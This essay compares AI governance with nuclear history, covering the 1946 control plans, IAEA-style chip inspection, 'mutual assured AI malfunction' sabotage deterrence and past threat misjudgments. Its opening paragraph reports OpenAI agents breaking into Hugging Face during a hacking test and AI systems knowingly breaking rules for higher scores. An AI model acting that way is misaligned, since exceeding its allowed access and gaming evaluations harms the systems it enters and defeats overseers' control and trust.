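AI's ability to act on its own is the hardest difference to fit into nuclear thinking. A bomb does nothing until someone uses it, so nuclear strategists could usually assume that a country controlled its weapons. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn a better score. If a country can't control its superintelligence, winning the race may harm it as much as coming second. Leaders who believed this would have a stronger reason for restraint than leaders had in the nuclear case.

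### Why the plans of 1946 failed

The most ambitious attempt to control nuclear technology came within a year of Hiroshima. In January 1946 the US government asked a committee to design a system of international control. Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, chaired it with David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led their technical advisers and was the main author of their report.

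A reactor built to make electricity also makes plutonium, so inspectors would have to catch countries secretly misusing plants they were allowed to run. To avoid relying on such inspections, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from countries. An international Atomic Development Authority would have owned all uranium and thorium mines and controlled the industry, while countries did only peaceful work under licence (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). Inspectors would not have had to judge a country's intentions, because running its own uranium mine would have broken the rules. The Authority would also have done research, since an agency that only enforced rules might not recognise a new threat.

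President Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN's new atomic commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He had added sanctions for violators to the plan, and no member of the Security Council could veto them. Under the plan, the United States would start destroying its bombs only after the system was in place.

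The Soviet Union replied with the Gromyko Plan, under which the United States would have had to disarm before there were controls to detect hidden Soviet work. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors and abandon its own bomb project, which it was secretly pursuing with stolen American research, while the United States still had its weapons. Each plan required the other side to take the first risk, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

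The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even if its terms had been more generous. Soviet officials had shown cautious interest in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Baruch changed, but Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that the plan faced more obstacles than it would have taken to stop it. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, they had distrusted each other increasingly since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the US administration had given up hope of an agreement.

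Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the episode, mostly about politics. Radical proposals can become official policy after a shock, but their supporters may want quite different things. Such proposals probably need backing from officials who think mainly about national power, some of whom may be cynical about cooperating. Scientists can shape a plan, as Oppenheimer did, but opponents can dismiss them as naive. Public opinion also has a strong influence, although people may be badly informed. Secrecy makes good decisions harder. Governments mostly improvise, with short-term aims and poor information. Even governments that want a workable agreement find it hard to reach one, and a country that tries to cooperate can lose part of its lead.

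These lessons carry over to AI fairly well because they depend on how governments behave, not on how the weapons work. The United States and China would have the same argument over who goes first in negotiating almost any AI treaty. Washington would want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it slowed its own labs, and Beijing would want the American labs to slow down first. But the lessons come from a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed how it ended. Historians also know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, so explanations of the Soviet refusal are less certain.

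The 1946 plan also depended on the belief that uranium was rare. By the 1950s, uranium had turned out to be much more common, which made controlling every mine impractical. The IAEA, founded in 1957, took on the smaller job of checking what countries do with nuclear material, without owning the world's supply.

### What inspectors would count

The IAEA's inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material from power stations and research reactors to make bombs. They treat 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. For each plant they calculate

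material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals) − (departures + closing stock)

If the discrepancy in a plant's nuclear material is much larger than the likely measurement error, the plant's operators have to explain it. Seals and cameras protect the stock between visits, and inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths to pick up tiny traces of undeclared material. Afina and Lewis consider these inspections extraordinarily successful, apart from the failure to uncover Iraq's weapons programme in the late 1980s.

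For AI, inspectors would count advanced chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the best case for this. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Governments could give every chip an identity number and record who owns it. An auditor could then send coded challenges to chips at random, and a slow reply might mean the chip was busy with a secret training run. Countries that refused inspection could not import advanced chips.

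Belfield also argues that inspectors could check the data centres used to train AI, in response to critics who say that nobody can inspect software. A finished model is only a file, but by 2030 the largest training run might need a data centre that uses 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. The IAEA's first rules were narrow too, covering only research reactors and small power reactors, and countries accepted stricter ones over several decades.

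Chips are much harder to police than plutonium. They leave no radioactive traces, and nearly all of them are used for legitimate work, so counting them doesn't reveal what anyone is using them for. Hatz cites the researcher Baker, who thinks checks on AI could become about as manageable as those on nuclear weapons if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods early.

Many chips are already outside any such system, including restricted chips in China equivalent to roughly a million H100s. Regulators have often used 10^26 calculations as the threshold for giving a training run extra scrutiny. If an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about 29,000 of them could finish a run of that size in 100 days. A million could do nearly 35 such runs at once.

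The problem gets worse every year because training a model of a given ability takes less and less computing power. Suppose that better methods cut the amount needed each year to a sixth of the year before. A model that now takes 29,000 chips to train would take about 800 in two years and about 130 in three, few enough to fit in one large room. The plutonium needed for a bomb can't fall like this because there is a physical minimum, and the IAEA has used its 8 kg figure for decades.

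An inspection agency could lower its computing-power threshold each year, but it would then have to watch many more sites. Belfield accepts that big algorithmic improvements would make his proposals much less attractive. The agency would therefore have the best chance of catching the first lab to reach a dangerous ability, because that lab needs the most computing power, and a much worse chance of catching later ones. If any of these labs published its model, inspectors couldn't get the copies back.

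Some proposals go beyond counting chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to work on superintelligence, proposes limiting the size of training runs and restricting certain research in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Limits on research would slow the fall in costs, but inspectors would have to monitor what scientists think about and discuss, which is far more intrusive than weighing plutonium. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would have auditors examine the models and let a network of government AI institutes pause development. Examining models would give inspectors better evidence of danger, but companies and governments would have to show foreigners their most valuable secrets.

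The IAEA model also has a political weakness. The agency's compulsory inspections are for countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China never made that promise, and they accept only limited, voluntary inspections. An AI agency would have to restrain the leading powers, because they build the most capable models. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Its alternative is an international monopoly on advanced AI, an idea similar to the one that failed in 1946.

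### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that can't agree on inspections may turn to threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their proposal for such threats "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

MAIM assumes that a country that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, that its rivals know this and watch its progress, and that they can sabotage its project before it succeeds. If all three assumptions are true, no country can expect to finish such a project alone, and each has a reason not to try. The threatened attacks would escalate from secret sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities.

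Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the premise about domination because China is probably only months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI did all the research needed to build its successors. They propose this full automation as a "red line" at which rivals would step in.

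MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence discourages a country from using a weapon by threatening retaliation, while MAIM relies on attacking first to stop a country from finishing one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this. They say they use the parallel to help explain the idea, and they compare MAIM instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This is a good answer to critics who say MAIM lacks the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, but it also means that the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is no evidence for MAIM. Iran is a discouraging example too, because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

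**Detection.** Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies who count chips and data centres could miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason. Spies could also wrongly conclude that a country is racing for superintelligence when it is buying large numbers of chips for an ordinary cloud service.

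False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has started a dash for superintelligence, and that spies raise the alarm in 90% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

About two alarms in three would be false. A government could wait for better evidence, but it might then be too late to act.

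**Timing.** MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that fully automated research may lead to superintelligence too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Companies could also approach the red line by automating a little more each month, without giving rivals a clear reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the final stage taking months or years. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, no rival has tested which cyberattacks on the American power grid would bring a military response, even though nobody knows exactly where that line is.

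A more precise red line would have its own drawback. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that one researcher, discussing such limits, said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. A rule such as "no more than 1,000 AI agents doing research" is easy to state, but a lab could obey it by using 999 more capable agents.

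Sabotage may only delay a rival's AI project rather than stop it. MIRI notes that developers can return to a saved copy of a damaged model. It also notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm used against Iran's uranium plant, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going at a slower pace.

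A delay might not be enough to deter anyone. Suppose that a government values winning at 100 and that a failed attempt would cost it 10. If *q* is the chance that sabotage stops the project, the race is still worth running when

100 × (1 − *q*) > 10 × *q*

The government would give up only if it thought sabotage had more than a 91% chance of working. If its rivals also threatened a wider war and raised its loss from failure to 100, a 50% chance would be enough. Countries that doubted their ability to sabotage a project would therefore be tempted to threaten something much worse than sabotage.

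**Escalation.** *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if labs became hard to sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think a similar gamble is more likely if one side can see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise argues that leaders who feared for their country's survival might accept the risk of nuclear war.

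Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Frightened governments with poor information might attack each other's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Agreed steps, regular talks and inspections would at least give those governments chances to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the temptation to sabotage would exist anyway, but this doesn't show that threats would make the race safer. MAIM is much more convincing as a description of a real danger than as a way to keep the peace.

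Other strategists take nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Nuclear rivalry became more stable when each side put missiles in submarines that the other couldn't destroy, because neither then had to fire first to avoid losing its weapons. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the American AI industry more resilient for similar reasons, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects in ways that could look like a major escalation.

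They disagree mainly about what a well-protected AI project could do. A submarine that survives an attack lets its owner retaliate but not win the war. Protecting an AI project would frighten rivals if the project could produce a weapon that defeated every other country, but it would remove a reason to attack if AI gave its owner only a modest and temporary advantage. The effect of protection therefore depends more on how far AI will change military power than on anything in nuclear history.

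### Biotechnology and electricity

Electricity is probably the most common alternative to the nuclear comparison. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine because AI has many civilian uses and comes mainly from civilian engineers. The comparison is a good guide to how AI might spread through the economy, and it gives good reason to doubt that governments could ban all military uses. It is a poor guide to the largest risks because, unlike a power station, an AI model can be stolen by copying a file and can break into another company's computers without being told to.

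Biotechnology matches AI on more of the eight features than nuclear weapons do. Civilian researchers lead the field, most of their work is useful, and a small part of it could kill millions of people. Dangerous knowledge is easy to copy, and a leak may be impossible to reverse. The two fields differ mainly in scarce inputs, since making an engineered virus takes far less equipment than training a frontier model. Chips therefore give governments a point of control over AI that they lack in biology, and in this respect AI is closer to nuclear weapons.

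Biotechnology also offers models for regulating AI. Afina and Lewis suggest a body like the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to test a drug in stages before they sell it. They also recommend studying the rules on human gene editing, because countries with very different values have tried to regulate it. AI companies have already based safety levels on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. But drug regulation mainly protects patients and trial volunteers, while an AI company could lose control of a model, or use it to build a stronger one, before offering it to anyone.

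The AI Frontiers critique of nuclear-style control recommends working through existing regulators and standards bodies. These could handle unsafe medical software or a biased loan system well, but it is harder to see how they would stop two governments from racing towards superintelligence. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent. It banned an entire class of weapons but created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme. Critics who reject an IAEA for AI because software is hard to inspect would likely face the same problem with a treaty modelled on the convention.

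Even biotechnology offers little experience of dealing with a technology that can plan, as AI can. A virus can evolve resistance to a drug, but it can't learn how a quarantine works and look for a way out.

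## Past technologies that governments underrated or overrated

People who fear AI often point out that the US government took two years to act on Einstein's warning about the atomic bomb, while people who think the fear is exaggerated can cite the Iraqi weapons that American troops never found. We can learn little from either example without knowing what evidence officials had at the time and considering the less famous cases in which they made the opposite mistake.

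### The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1941

German chemists split uranium atoms in December 1938. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia University arranged for Enrico Fermi to brief the US Navy on the military possibilities. The Navy asked for updates and did nothing more, according to Henry Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who received it on 11 October 1939. The letter said that a uranium bomb might destroy a whole port but could be too heavy for an aeroplane, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the Bureau of Standards. The committee told him within three weeks that a bomb was possible.

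The government then put very little money into uranium research. The committee's first $6,000 arrived in February 1940, and by November researchers had spent only about half of it. In June 1940, Briggs's advisers wanted $140,000 for measurements and a trial experiment on whether a chain reaction would work. The first contract, signed that November, gave Columbia $40,000 for both. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at MIT had a budget of several million dollars.

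Some of this caution was reasonable. Szilard (1939) admitted in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, a memorandum to Briggs, that nobody could confidently predict whether his proposed pile of graphite and uranium would work. Radar, by contrast, was already useful in the war. But doubt about the result was a good reason to run the experiment. Even at a 1% chance of leading to a weapon that could decide a war, $140,000 was a very low price for finding out. Briggs's committee may have judged the odds about right, but it put too little effort into the problem.

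British scientists moved faster because they had a better idea of the bomb's size. In March 1940 two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that about a kilogram of pure uranium-235 might be enough. A committee code-named MAUD spent the next year checking the calculation. In July 1941 its report estimated that ten kilograms would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that one could be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the British report's influence in Washington partly to the standing of the scientists behind it.

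Briggs had received the British papers too, but he put them in his safe without showing them to his committee and hardly responded. In late August the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States, supposedly to discuss radar, and went to ask Briggs why Britain had heard so little from him. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* quotes Oliphant describing Briggs as "inarticulate and unimpressive".

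Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had his own copy of the British draft. He explained the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, almost two years after Einstein's letter arrived. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt authorized Bush to find out whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, but not to start production. A month later, American reviewers agreed that a bomb would work and estimated that separating the uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million.

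The optimists were right that an atomic bomb could be built, but they badly underestimated the effort. The first test took place in July 1945, and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge alone cost more than $1 billion. Those pressing for a bomb also overrated Germany. They thought it had a two-year lead and might have a usable weapon by 1942 or 1943, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. But the German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and its physicists worked mainly on a reactor. The American government had at first underrated the technology, and the mistaken belief about Germany's progress helped persuade it to act.

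### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them but then built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian biotechnology. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* puts the programme's workforce at about 65,000, across 40 to 50 sites.

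Western governments had largely stopped looking for biological weapons threats. In *Nuclear blindness*, Davis (1999) writes that they closed intelligence desks, lost the staff who understood the subject, and came to believe that only "the size of the bang" mattered. In 1979 a senior British official still called the biological threat nebulous.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk after workers failed to replace a filter, and at least 68 people died. The first rumours appeared in October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts how American analysts re-examined satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant. Soviet officials attributed the deaths to tainted meat.

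The analysts soon worked out roughly what had happened. In March 1980, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* found a "high probability" that the plant still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence of current production. The US government therefore knew of illegal work at one site, but not that this work was a small part of a national industry.

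The CIA consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, who doubted its account that the anthrax at Sverdlovsk had come from a military plant. In 1988 he called the tainted-meat story "completely plausible". In the early 1980s the agencies had also accused the Soviet Union's allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a poison known as "yellow rain". Investigators, including Meselson, eventually found that accusation unsubstantiated, which probably strengthened his doubts about Sverdlovsk. But the agencies were right about Sverdlovsk, and after visiting in 1992 and 1993 Meselson concluded that the anthrax had come from the plant.

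The West learned the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The American and British governments protested privately to Moscow in May 1990. Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that senior officials chose to keep lying, and that some of them also misled President Gorbachev. The first Western inspectors arrived in January 1991, about seventeen years after Biopreparat began.

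In 1969 the CIA described the Soviet military as sceptical of biological weapons. Smithson also criticises this assessment as "far off the mark", which seems unfair. By her own account, Soviet commanders were losing interest in these weapons in the late 1960s, until the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov won the leadership over to genetic engineering. The decree that launched the modern programme was not issued until 1971. The bigger mistake was to keep relying on the CIA's view after it had gone out of date.

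Some of the later claims about how much the Soviet programme could produce may be too high. The CIA and the Pentagon concluded that Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, exaggerated its capacity, though visitors to one of its factories found ten 20,000-litre fermenters. The programme's military purpose is harder to establish. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the official files are still secret and that Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions.

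The Soviets made the opposite error about the United States. Davis writes that Moscow didn't believe the Americans would be foolish enough to give up such weapons. Soviet scientists who joined the programme were at first told they were defending their country against an aggressive American programme, which no longer existed.

### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo punctured bags of the nerve gas sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. Fourteen people died and more than 6,000 were injured. The cult had over $1 billion in assets and had recruited scientists to make chemical and biological weapons, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). The investigators found that no American agency had thought the cult dangerous, and one counter-terrorism officer told them it was not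 "on anybody's radar screen". The agencies were looking mainly for weapons programmes run by states.

Japan's police knew much more. Sarin had killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, and that November a police laboratory found a chemical left by decaying sarin in soil near one of Aum's buildings. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) reports the later account of Takashi Kakimi, who then headed the national police's criminal affairs bureau. He said his bureau drew up a plan to search the cult's buildings, but senior officers decided on 15 December that a search would be premature. They set a new date in early March, missed it, and then settled on 22 March, which turned out to be two days after the attack.

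The public also had some warning. On 1 January 1995 the Yomiuri, a national newspaper, reported the sarin traces on its front page, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. Kakimi explained that the police lacked the evidence to arrest suspects in the two kidnapping cases they planned to use as grounds for a search. Tokyo's police, who had the people and equipment for a big operation, joined the investigation only at the end of February. The police correctly suspected the group of having sarin, but they handled the case like an ordinary criminal one, in which waiting for better evidence does little harm.

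Aum's biological weapons failed. The cult sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain, and neighbours complained only about the smell. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who interviewed members of the cult, explained in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe for nerve gas, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Officials who ignored Aum's biological weapons were therefore lucky, but ignoring its chemists had serious consequences.

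After the attack, many people began to overrate the threat instead. The Spokesman-Review reported in November 1995 that Senator Sam Nunn had called terrorism of this kind the "top national security threat for years to come". *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several senior figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. None happened in that time. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that the sender worked at a US Army laboratory. Better policing may have prevented something worse, but the forecasters had presented an attack as close to inevitable.

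### The missile gap and the cybernetics scare

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, began warning of a "missile gap".

In August 1960, US intelligence agencies disagreed about how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have ready by the middle of 1961. The Air Force expected 200, the CIA expected 150, and the Army and Navy expected 50. In September 1961, after a year of photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four.

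The analysts had mostly estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make, not how many they were making. The first Soviet model was expensive and slow to fuel, so Khrushchev decided to wait for a better one. President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap because U-2 spy planes had found few launch sites, but the flights were secret, so he couldn't use the pictures to answer his critics. The United States was well ahead, but it still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

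Soviet work on computers caused a smaller scare in the United States. In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party adopted cybernetics, the study of control through feedback (as in a thermostat), as a tool for running the economy. The CIA set up a team to follow the subject. In October 1962 Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger warned that an all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give Moscow "a tremendous advantage", and that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be managing whole industries. Kennedy's science adviser convened a panel of experts to investigate.

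Soviet scientists had proposed a national computer network for planning, but ministries didn't want to share their data or power, and each built its own incompatible system. By 1970 the Soviet Union was copying IBM's computers. Schlesinger had mistaken an official ambition for a working programme, but his mistake did little harm because the US government took little action on it.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

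In 1982 Japan's industry ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason and converse. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan might dominate the computer industry, and called for a national response. The Pentagon's billion-dollar Strategic Computing Initiative was partly that response.

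American fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project was reasonable, because Japanese companies were taking the memory chip market from American ones and had already done something similar with televisions. But the project cost only about $400 million, and it depended on special machines for logical reasoning that ordinary computers soon overtook. When it ended in 1992, Japan's trade ministry gave the software away, and few people wanted it. The American Strategic Computing Initiative also missed its most ambitious goals, though it paid for useful work on speech recognition and parallel computing.

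Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that AI would matter a great deal, but they picked the wrong country and method and expected it several decades too early. An official who dismissed AI in 1992 because of Japan's failure would have made a worse mistake than one who worried about it in 1983.

### Iraq's weapons

Iraq had a serious biological weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Davis reports that Iraq said it had 25 missiles with biological warheads ready by the end of 1990. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) lists this programme and South Africa's among those the CIA missed, though American commanders were worried enough to vaccinate many of their troops against anthrax.

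Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from UN inspectors for four years. It destroyed its weapons in 1991, but in secret and with few records, so it couldn't later prove they were gone. In 1999 Davis wrote that the inspectors had "no confidence" that Iraq had abandoned its biological programme. Their distrust was reasonable after years of lying, but it wasn't evidence of new weapons.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied heavily on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American officers had not questioned directly. The agencies also thought some aluminium tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's specialists, who knew the most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were for rockets, and the State Department's analysts doubted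 the whole nuclear case. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

Richard Betts, a political scientist who studies intelligence failures, later argued that analysts couldn't responsibly have concluded in 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, but should have made clear how little direct evidence they had. Kaufmann put more of the blame on political leaders, who could choose which secrets to release and faced an opposition reluctant to challenge them after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both can be right, since the agencies were overconfident and the White House then made their conclusions sound even more certain.

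### Why officials misjudge threats

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of surprise. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, but the signs of an attack on Hawaii, which look obvious in retrospect, were mixed up with many more that pointed to Southeast Asia, the Soviet Union or nowhere in particular. Wohlstetter called the useful signs "signals" and the rest "noise", and argued that nobody could reliably tell them apart before the attack.

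Her account fits Sverdlovsk, where the first evidence was a rumour in an émigré newspaper, better than it fits Aum, where the Japanese police had already picked out the signal. Betts's 1978 article "Analysis, War, and Decision" better explains that kind of failure. It argues that warnings often exist but leaders don't act on them, and that most attempts to fix this create new problems. For example, analysts who warn more often will miss less, but their leaders will soon stop listening.

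A simple calculation shows what Betts's trade-off involves. Suppose that ignoring a real threat costs *M*, responding to a false one costs *F*, and a response always prevents the harm. A government that thinks the threat has probability *p* of being real should respond when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed threat would cost 49 times as much as a false alarm, the government should respond to anything above 2%. It would then often respond to threats that turned out not to exist, without having misjudged anything. A more expensive response needs stronger evidence. If responding to a false alarm would cost half as much as missing a real threat, *p* must be above one third. The same evidence about Iraq could therefore justify sending inspectors but not an army.

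Officials can underrate a threat because it has no precedent. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". No country had built an atomic bomb in 1939, and no cult had attacked a city with nerve gas before Matsumoto. But a vivid precedent can also mislead officials. Sputnik made hundreds of Soviet missiles easy to imagine, and Iraq's past deceptions made new ones seem certain.

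Secrecy has made weapons programmes harder to judge. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for well over a decade. Secrecy also prolonged the false alarm over a Soviet lead in missiles, because Eisenhower couldn't show the public the U-2 photographs that cast doubt on it. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons so secretly that few believed it had done so.

**Disagreement among experts.** Officials can use disagreement as a reason to wait, as they did with the atomic bomb, or listen to the experts they prefer, as they did with Iraq's aluminium tubes. The experts with the most relevant knowledge were right about the tubes. But even specialists disagreed widely about how much anthrax the Sverdlovsk plant had released. Meselson estimated at most a gram, while the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated as much as 10 kilograms.

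An agency's mission can affect which threats it overrates or overlooks. The Air Force gave the highest estimate of Soviet missiles, and it would operate most of the American missiles built in response. American agencies that tracked other countries' weapons programmes overlooked one run by a cult. It's hard to tell bias from specialisation in such cases, since an agency also knows most about the threats it exists to counter.

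Feigenbaum's warning about Japan helped bring money to his own field. Zilinskas describes how Soviet biologists "play the military card" to get genetic engineering accepted after the government had suppressed genetics for decades. Their interest doesn't prove them wrong, and Szilard was also asking for money for his own research. Because of such rewards, officials will hear more warnings, both true and false, about threats that somebody has an interest in fighting.

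### The warnings that nobody remembers

These cases can't show how often governments make each error, because people remember some outcomes much better than others.

| | The threat was real | The threat was absent or much smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | If officials ignored the warning, it becomes a famous failure, like Aum. If they prevented the harm, the warning may look false | If officials acted, it becomes a famous overreaction, like Iraq. If they ignored the warning, people usually forget it |
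| Nobody warned | People remember a surprise, once they discover it | Nothing happens and nobody writes about it |

Suppose experts give a government 200 warnings, of which 10 are true, and officials ignore half of the true ones (five) and half of the false ones (95). Historians write books about the five, and readers conclude that officials should have listened to the people they ignored. But acting on all the ignored warnings would have been wrong 19 times out of 20. It might still have been worthwhile if the five disasters were bad enough, but readers can't tell that from the books alone.

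The historical record occasionally includes false warnings that governments ignored. In 1957 a committee of prominent Americans, frightened by Soviet missiles, urged Eisenhower to spend more than $20 billion on fallout shelters. He declined, and the Soviets did not build a large missile force as soon as the committee expected. Few people know about his decision, though it saved more money than the Fifth Generation scare cost.

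Prevention also distorts the record, because a threat that was stopped can look overrated. If the Japanese police had searched Aum's buildings in December 1994 and found a sarin laboratory, many people would have doubted that a religious group had ever planned to gas the subway. A fair count of underrated and overrated threats would have to start with a list of warnings made before anyone knew the outcome, which historians rarely have.

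### Do governments overrate rivals and underrate everything else?

A popular explanation for many of these errors is that states overrate their rivals' technology and underrate dangers that don't come from a rival. This is plausible because a rival gives armies a reason to ask for money and politicians someone to blame, while an accident or a small cult gives them neither.

| Case | Was there a rival? | What officials got wrong | Does it fit? |
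|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–41 | Yes, Germany | Underrated the bomb, then overrated German progress | Partly |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | Underrated the programme's size | No |
| Aum before March 1995 | No | Underrated it | Yes |
| Terrorism with such weapons after 1995 | No | Many overrated how soon it would come | No |
| Missile gap | Yes | Overrated it | Yes |
| Soviet cybernetics | Yes | Overrated it | Yes |
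| Fifth Generation | Yes, though an ally | Overrated it | Yes |
| Iraq's weapons in 2002 | Yes | Overrated them | Yes |

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest exception to this pattern. The Soviet Union was the United States' greatest rival, the programme was illegal, and American officials were eager to accuse the Soviets of breaking treaties, yet they underestimated the programme about tenfold. The atomic bomb also fits the pattern poorly. Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt mentioned Germany, but the US government spent almost nothing on the bomb for the next two years.

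Only the Aum case supports the claim about dangers without a rival, and the same danger doesn't fit the pattern after 1995. Disease is another exception, since in 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never arrived. Four of the five overrated cases in the table involve rivals, but they are weaker evidence for the pattern than they seem because scholars of threat inflation mostly study wars and arms races.

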